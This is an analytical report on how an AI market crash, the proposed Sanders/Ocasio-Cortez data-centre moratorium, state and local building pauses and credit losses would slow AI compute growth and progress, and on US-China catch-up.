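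AI labs that survived a crash could benefit from cheap chips in the same way. If rents fell by 90%, a lab could cut its compute budget by 80% and still rent twice as much compute. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money and conviction might even speed up their research. One participant in the discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* said that researchers who no longer had to produce the next commercial model could try new designs on these chips.

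But such a large fall in price is less likely for AI chips, because most of the fibre laid in the boom was unused, whereas most AI chips are in use soon after they are sold. Cheap capacity would also not last as long. Fibre ducts last for decades, and engineers can replace the cable inside them fairly cheaply, while chips wear out or become outdated within years.

Frontier labs' needs also grow much faster than a web company's did in 2003. If a lab wants four times as much compute every year, halving the price offsets only six months of that growth. After that the lab needs more chips, and suppliers who have just lost a lot of money may be slow to build more data centres.

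Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, points out that AI data centres are poorly suited to storage and most other ordinary computing, and that many are far from large cities. Distance may matter less than he thinks, though. A reader of Transformer noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. A remote training site could therefore serve chatbot users quite well if its chips suited the work.

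### Would a crash delay advanced AI?

Benjamin Todd expects a crash to cause a modest delay. He argues that share prices can collapse without a large fall in investment, because hyperscalers earn steady revenue from other businesses. That happened in 2022, when Nvidia's share price fell by more than half from its peak but OpenAI still trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT. Todd also thinks that past investment has secured much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capex now, the effects might take a couple of years to appear, and by then better models might have attracted new investment.

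He has become less sure of the first point, because companies now borrow more to pay for compute and hyperscalers spend a larger share of their revenue on it. If AI shares fell by half, he might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI will transform the economy. Part of that change would reflect the possible causes of the fall. Investors might sell because customers were using AI less than expected or because models had stopped improving, and either would be a reason to expect slower progress even if the crash itself did no harm.

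Others expect the most important research to survive almost intact. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would mainly hit investments that depend on one particular future. For example, investors are betting both on a few countries running AI for the whole world and on every country building its own data centres, and these bets cannot both pay off. The leading labs depend less on any one such outcome. He expects them to have lower valuations, somewhat less compute and a little more trouble hiring, but thinks many of their researchers care more about the work than the money. He also says companies have already committed most of the funding for the next few years' compute, perhaps including all that AGI would need.

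Leicht is right about commitments for chips already running, but suppliers still have to borrow to build much of the promised capacity. His claim about AGI is much weaker, since nobody knows how much compute AGI would require. He wrote soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, and the labs have since signed far larger contracts, which shows that they did not expect the existing pipeline to be enough.

The case for a long delay is that AI has improved while investment and the number of researchers grew exponentially, so progress would slow if investment merely stopped growing. A commenter on Todd's essay contrasts this with the iPhone. Apple had over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would hardly have slowed the phone's development, whereas AI developers can usually turn more money into more compute. A crash might also discourage people from entering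 the field, leaving fewer researchers to find better algorithms.

Slower model improvement could make investors hold back and labs cut costs, which would slow improvement further. The commenter who mentioned the iPhone came to think this loop less likely after Todd pointed out how much compute growth was already under way. That growth delays the shortage and gives labs time to release better models first, but the delay does not help if investors stay away for several years. By the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, a lab whose research compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling would be a year behind after two years.

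OpenAI is the most exposed of the big labs, and its forecasts give an idea of how large the effect could be. From 2026 to 2030, it expects to receive $840 billion from customers and to need $278 billion from investors, lenders and its own reserves. It plans to spend $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the same period. If it had none of that $278 billion and cut every kind of compute equally, it would have about a third less compute. Under the proportional rule, that would put it three months behind if its compute would otherwise have quadrupled every year, or seven months behind if it would have doubled.

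If half of the compute budget went to research, as in 2025, and the entire cut fell on that half, the delay would be nine to 18 months. This estimate exaggerates the effect of a crash in 2027, because OpenAI already has some of the money. It assumes, however, that customers keep paying as planned. If revenue fell a third short of the forecast, OpenAI would lose as much money as it would by losing all its outside finance and reserves.

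## Can governments or local opposition cut the build-out?

Local opposition can stop individual data centres, but it has probably reduced total spending by only a few per cent so far, because companies can often wait or build elsewhere. A national moratorium that also halted sites under construction could set AI development back by several months within its first year. Such a bill is before Congress, but President Trump wants more data centres and would almost certainly veto it.

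### The federal moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) is the most direct attempt to stop the build-out. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, H.R. 9442, in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

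The Senate bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks designed for at least 20 kilowatts each. Twenty megawatts is 2% of the power of the one-gigawatt site Deloitte describes as typical, so the bill would cover almost every new AI data centre.

Under the bill, companies could not start new projects, continue work already under way or upgrade existing sites. Because the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, the ban on upgrades might prevent a company from putting newer chips into an old building. Companies could keep running the machines they already had.

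The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that require the federal government to approve AI products before their release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevent AI from displacing people from their jobs. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and allow nearby communities to reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress might need years to agree on all this.

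One of the sponsors' stated aims is to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez also mentioned surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who have said they would support a slowdown if other countries did the same. To put pressure on those countries, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that strict, so the ban would apply almost everywhere.

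### Its prospects

The moratorium bill was unlikely to advance when it appeared, and most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. At the start of July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was still not considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of that month, Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, was threatening one if his party won the House (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

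The Democrats then won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

A week after the election, Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His would be easier to lift than Sanders's because it would last only until Congress guaranteed that data centres would not raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. The economist Matt Hasan accepts that households should not pay for data centres' power, but he called a national moratorium a "blunt and economically costly response" in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

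On November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

Neither version has moved since. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists the House bill as pending in Pallone's committee. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets on January 3, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Other Democrats prefer to regulate data centres. On December 1 Greg Landsman, who also sits on Pallone's committee, described a package that would make developers pay for their power and grid connections, disclose their water use and give up secrecy agreements with officials (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

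Even milder bills have failed. In September the House voted 417 to 3 to have state regulators consider charging large data centres the full cost of grid upgrades. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

A moratorium would be much harder to enact. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all are present. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the sponsors would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump's term runs until January 2029, by which time most of the large sites now under construction should be open.

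### States and towns

States can act faster than Congress, particularly where a governor can impose a pause without the legislature. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did so on July 14, imposing the country's first statewide moratorium.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | What it stops | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since July | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | After an environmental study, expected to take about a year |
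| Maine | Vetoed in the spring | Sites of 20 megawatts or more | November 2027 |
| New Mexico | Governor-elect has promised it for her first day | New large projects | Once the state has new rules, perhaps after 18 months |
| Oregon | Proposed for the 2027 session | New large data centres | After three years |
| Colorado | A legislator is drafting it | New sites that need hundreds of megawatts | Once the state has new rules |

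New York's order is narrower than a ban on construction. It pauses discretionary permits, such as those for wetlands, air and water, that were pending or incomplete on July 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education.

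Estimates of how much building the order affects vary widely. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts it at $10 billion, about 1% of TrendForce's total for worldwide capex in 2026. But projects needing more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). If all of these were data centres, they would be worth over $450 billion at Deloitte's typical cost. The lower figure is probably closer to what the order has stopped, because the queue includes other large electricity users and many applicants never build. New York had only six data centres in planning in February, according to Pew figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026).

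Fifteen states had proposed data centre moratoriums by August, but only New York's had taken effect (Jefferson Public Radio, *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*, 2026). Maine's governor vetoed the state's moratorium because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

When legislators in New Mexico proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Governor-elect Deb Haaland now supports it, and so does Nathan Small, an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One of the legislators who proposed it suspects that late supporters want to weaken the rules that follow the moratorium.

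Towns and counties have gone further than states. They had enacted about 100 moratoriums by June, mostly in the Midwest and Southeast, according to Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*. Ohio, Oregon and Arizona had also paused tax breaks for new data centres, which makes building there more expensive but doesn't prevent it. In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns have passed moratoriums. However, the state's governor-elect is open to tax incentives for data centres in places that are losing coal plants, according to KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

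Most state and local politicians behind these pauses want time to write rules on electricity, water and noise. If companies then had to pay more for power, they would probably still build data centres. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $610 million at an assumed price of $70 each. A 50% higher price would add about $300 million a year, much less than the nearly $4 billion of value the site's $23 billion of servers would lose each year over a six-year life.

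### What the counts of blocked projects mean

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The research group's second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

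The fall does not show that opposition weakened. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one. If developers avoid those places, there are no projects there to count.

The two quarters add up to $198 billion, more than a quarter of the $745 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for hyperscalers' capex in 2026. But subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, for several reasons:

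- The total combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and companies may still spend the money on the delayed ones.
- A project's value is its cost over its whole construction, which often takes two years or more, while capex is spending in one year.
- Developers propose more than they build, so some of the blocked projects would have failed anyway.
- A company that loses one site may spend the same money on another.

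The amount of computing power involved is also unclear. At Deloitte's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $198 billion would pay for about five gigawatts. If the announced values leave out the servers, the same sum represents about 13 gigawatts.

If opponents stopped half of the $198 billion for good, companies moved half of the stopped projects elsewhere, and the other half would have been built over three years, the loss would be very roughly $17 billion a year. That is 2% of the $957 billion that TrendForce expects for 2026. If opponents kept blocking projects at this rate for three years, the yearly loss would grow to about $100 billion, which is a tenth of 2026 spending but would be a smaller share by then because total spending is growing.

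### Are projects stopped or moved?

The data centre industry expects most of the affected projects to move. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, made the same prediction in an Associated Press report that The News Minute carried as *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. Both have an interest in discouraging other states from doing the same. But Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* reports that Sid Jha, who runs a company that sells climate-risk services, also expects data centres to move to states with friendlier rules.

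Total spending kept growing fast despite record opposition in the first half of 2026, which fits this prediction. This is weak evidence, because higher memory prices explain part of the rise and most of the money went to projects that began long before then.

The more a company has already spent on a site, the less likely it is to move. One that holds only an option on some land can leave cheaply. A company that has finished the building and power supply for a typical one-gigawatt site has about $15 billion tied up, and if it needs a 12% return, a year's delay costs it $1.8 billion. Once the servers are in place, the total rises to $38 billion. A year's delay then costs $4.6 billion, plus nearly $4 billion in lost server value. Late opposition therefore costs the company more, but by then the company also has more reason to stay and negotiate.

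Lost revenue makes waiting even less attractive. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is worth $15 billion a year. A company that could earn half that from a new site would rather pay a few billion dollars more to build elsewhere than wait a year.

But moving also takes time. The company has to find another large site with power and then spend about two years building. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) says that perhaps half of the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, and that trouble getting electricity is a big reason. A company that leaves New York may face a longer wait for electricity in another state.

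Relocation also gets harder as more states impose limits. New York has never attracted the largest AI sites, so its moratorium displaces little. A ban in Texas or Virginia, which have far more data centres, would matter much more. Texas has just elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on curbing data centres. If several large states stopped building at once, the others would probably not have enough spare power for all the displaced projects.

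### How far a national freeze would set AI back

Sponsors of the Sanders bill and opponents who fear losing to China both assume that a moratorium would slow American AI. How soon it would do so depends on what the law stops.

A national version of New York's order, which held up permits for a year, would have little effect before 2029, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would finish the sites they had started. Companies could also replace old chips with newer ones that do more computing for the same power.

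The Sanders bill would have a much faster effect because it would halt unfinished sites and upgrades. If it took effect at the start of 2027, and assuming three-quarters of the world's new AI chips would otherwise have gone to the US, the world would add about 21 million H100-equivalents that year instead of the 82 million expected on the trend used earlier. The total stock would be 73 million by the end of the year instead of 134 million.

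That is slightly less computing power than if worldwide spending had halved. Under the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress would be about eight months behind after one year and 13 months behind after two. Under Gan's formula, in which extra compute yields less progress, the delay after one year would be less than two months. The leading labs might lose less by taking a larger share of the existing chips. These figures also exclude any catching up after the pause.

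A one-year freeze, even in this severe form, would probably delay AI progress by only months, because the 52 million H100-equivalents already sold would still be available for research. The strongest reason to expect a longer delay is that the moratorium would be hard to end. American developers could not expand at home until Congress agreed on laws about AI safety, jobs and energy.

Companies might expand abroad instead. If half of the displaced chips went into data centres in other countries, the first year's delay under the proportional rule would fall from eight months to about three. Few countries could power that many chips at short notice, though, and the bill's export ban is meant to keep the chips from going abroad. Most of them come from factories in Taiwan, so the ban would work only if the Commerce Department could also control shipments that never pass through the US. State moratoriums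 have no similar means of preventing relocation.

### Compared with a loss of credit

Lenders and investors could reduce data centre spending without any new law, and a company could not get around a lack of funding by moving to another state. A loss of credit could also take effect sooner than a pause on permits, because a builder short of cash can stop ordering servers within months.

But the richest companies could keep building without loans. Bank of America's forecast implies that without outside money, hyperscalers would have to cut their planned 2027 capex by 14%, to about $1 trillion, which is still more than in 2026. Oracle relies much more on outside money, and would have had to cut its fiscal 2026 capex by more than 40% to fund it from operating cash flow alone. Neoclouds and OpenAI would also struggle.

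A moratorium would stop Google as well as CoreWeave from building, but only where the law applied. It would probably raise chip rents, whereas rents would be falling if lenders pulled back because demand was weak. Those lenders could also return as soon as profits improved, but ending the Sanders moratorium would take an act of Congress.

A moratorium could also cause lenders to withdraw, because an unfinished data centre earns no rent to repay its loans. If one large state stopped projects, lenders might demand higher interest in other states too, or refuse to lend until a project had all its permits. Spending could then fall even in places without restrictions.

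## Would the lost time be made up later, and by whom?

AI developers would probably make up some of the time lost to a pause, but how much would depend on what had stopped. If research stopped while companies kept building data centres, labs would restart with far more chips than before and could progress very quickly. If building stopped, catching up would be slower because chip factories and construction crews cannot easily do two years' work in one. If only the United States stopped building, China would narrow the gap in computing power but would still have much less a year later.

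### If research stops but building continues

People who worry about an overhang usually imagine a ban on more capable AI that lasts, say, five years and then ends completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so the first training runs after it could be far larger than any before. Capabilities might return to their old trend within months, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new generation of models and society little time to adjust.

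Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the size of the jump. It covers the period up to the point when AI surpasses human scientists, and Gan assumes this period takes 18 months at full speed. The table shows what the formula implies if labs stop research at the start of this period while their compute keeps doubling every six months.

| Research pause | Time the period takes afterwards | Delay that remains |
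|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 7 months | 13 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 22 months |

The extra chips never make up for the whole pause, but they make its end more abrupt. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world's total, the period would take six months rather than four after a three-year pause.

Under the equations from Whitfill and colleagues, more of the lost time could be made up. Algorithms improve faster when they lag behind the compute available for experiments, because the easier ideas are still undiscovered. If compute had stayed on its old path, capabilities would eventually return to their old path too.

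Both results assume that companies keep buying chips as fast as before. Companies might slow their buying, because investors would have less reason to pay for more data centres if the models had stopped improving.

### If building stops but research continues

During a freeze on data centres, labs could still look for better algorithms on the chips they already had. Companies could save the money they would have spent and, where the law allowed, secure land, permits and grid connections. Some of the new algorithms might help mainly in large training runs, as the Transformer did, so their full benefit would come only after the next big data centres were built.

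Companies are less likely to stockpile finished chips. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a company that buys chips and stores them for a year gets only two-thirds of the computing power it could have bought with the same money at the end of that year.

Construction could restart fairly quickly at half-finished sites, but new sites would take about two years. Chip supply could be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the semiconductor supply chain as increasingly strained even without a backlog of orders, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The speed of recovery would therefore depend largely on whether chipmakers kept expanding during the freeze.

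If the whole world added no AI compute in 2027, the stock would stay at 52 million H100-equivalents, about 33 million of them added in 2026. Without the freeze, additions would keep growing 2.5-fold each year, and the stock would reach 337 million by the end of 2028.

| After the freeze | Stock at the end of 2028 | Stock reaches 337 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions return at once to the level they would have had without a freeze | 255 million | Late March 2029 | 3 months |
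| Faster growth: additions quadruple each year from their 2026 level | 183 million | Mid-June 2029 | 5–6 months |
| Normal growth: additions rise 2.5-fold each year from their 2026 level | 134 million | End of 2029 | 12 months |
| Slow restart: additions only match 2026 in the first year, then rise 2.5-fold a year | 85 million | November 2030 | 23 months |

The path with faster growth requires 131 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 525 million in 2029. Without a freeze, chipmakers would have supplied about 200 million and 510 million in those years, so they could meet this demand only if they had kept expanding through a year in which their main customers installed nothing. If they cancelled their new factories instead, a one-year freeze could cause a delay of almost two years.

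### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of other technologies for overhangs, cases where a steady trend stopped for some outside reason and then shot back up to its old path. It examined several hundred graphs of progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies, and found no good example.

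The land speed record came closest to making up the lost time. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

Optical cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in prices, although usable cost figures are missing.

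Several things could explain why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them after a conference the next year, but under stricter rules than before. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, researchers. And it can hold back the technology's most important input. AI developers buy most advanced AI chips, so chipmakers would probably invest less if AI stopped growing. Jet engine makers, by contrast, did not depend on racing cars, which used hardly any of the world's jet engines.

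The search is weak evidence about AI because so few technologies have stopped for outside reasons and then resumed. A reader of the group's blog pointed out that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Others suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. Tonnage figures seem to show the US navy catching up afterwards, but some appear to be wrong by a factor of ten, and a world war had begun by then.

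### Is it better to slow down now or later?

Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, argued for limiting the largest training runs almost as soon as possible. The compute used in these runs grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more compute. Gloor calls the period of rising spending the "ramp-up", which ends when the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to. After that, compute grows mainly because hardware gets cheaper.

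If AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives during the ramp-up, faster progress now mostly makes it arrive sooner. Developers can already increase their spending suddenly, so a pause would add little to the danger of a jump. Gloor also argues that slowing too late could be disastrous, while slowing too early might do little harm. Even perfect limits on compute would not stop algorithms from improving, so governments could not wait until AI was one step from being dangerous and then hold it there.

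The growth figures support slowing early. New compute grows about 2.5-fold a year while spending is rising, but would grow by only 30–50% a year if spending levelled off, so a year's pause now would prevent much more growth than a year's pause after that. An early pause would also interrupt the rise in spending, which happens partly because each generation of models earns enough to justify the next. Once spending has levelled off, a pause in training would not stop chips from getting cheaper, so developers could quickly return to the old trend.

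The opposing argument is that large training runs today make progress more gradual later, because they leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. They also give safety researchers more capable models to study. If transformative AI needs more compute than the ramp-up can provide, slowing now would lose those benefits. One argument in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* is that a freeze on building data centres would slow improvement in the best models, but dangerous systems might arrive quickly once compute became available, so the freeze would help only if people used the time for safety work.

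The risk of a jump in AI progress once restrictions end is a stronger objection to a research ban than to a building freeze, because after a building freeze someone still has to make and install the chips. Gloor's argument may also apply only for a limited time. If spending growth slows sharply in 2028, as most forecasters expect, the ramp-up has about two years left.

### If only one country slows down

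A country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, though this may take them longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops its research. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and both countries gain five points a month. The follower gets one of its five points from its own research and four from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because it would learn less from the leader as the gap shrank. At 15 points behind, it would learn only two points a month from the leader and gain three in total, and near the end it would gain little more than one. If it kept gaining five points a month, it would catch up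 in six months.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring them. Working backwards from these figures, he found that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If that share were 41%, with the same lag, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. A rival that depends less on copying is therefore more dangerous to a country that stops.

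In the model, the leader also pauses only its research. Construction continues, so its compute keeps growing and it can recover the lead later. If it paused for three years while the follower kept going, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, less than four months after restarting its research.

A country that stopped building would have no such reserve of new chips, but it could continue its research. Gan does not model this case, but his equations can be applied to it. They imply that a leader with constant compute would take about 32 months to make the progress that normally takes 18, and that the follower could not overtake it in that time even if its own compute kept doubling every six months. This result depends on Gan's assumptions, which imply that the follower's own research initially runs at only 13% of the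 leader's pace at the same capability.

The US has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, using the same data, reports that the US share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027, counting smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Such estimates are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million in April, but claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

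The next table combines the think tank's figures with the world stock used above. It assumes that the US has 72% of that stock and would receive three-quarters of new chips in 2027.

| Case | US, H100-equivalents | China, H100-equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 37 million | 4.6 million | 8 times |
| End of 2027, no freeze | 99 million | 8.8 million | 11 times |
| End of 2027, US building freeze | 37 million | 8.8 million | 4 times |
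| The same, and China gets a tenth of the chips the US could not install | 37 million | 15 million | 2.5 times |

The US would still be well ahead after a year, but its lead would be much smaller than without a freeze. If China's compute kept doubling every year, it would match the frozen US stock after about two more years, or a little over one if China also got the displaced chips.

China could not make enough chips itself to take full advantage of a freeze. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. China would gain much more from buying the American chips that a freeze left unsold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.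 Chipmakers that had lost their American customers would have a strong reason to lobby for weaker export controls.

China could catch up through distillation, which means training on other models' answers, as well as by adding compute. Its best models are about six and a half months behind American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the American lead in training compute, about 16-fold, would by itself imply a gap of 13 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which would help less if American models improved more slowly.

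If both countries agreed to pause research but kept building, the growing stock of chips would make cheating more tempting. In Gan's model, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. Freezing data centres in both countries would remove this problem, because the catch-up time shrinks only as compute grows.
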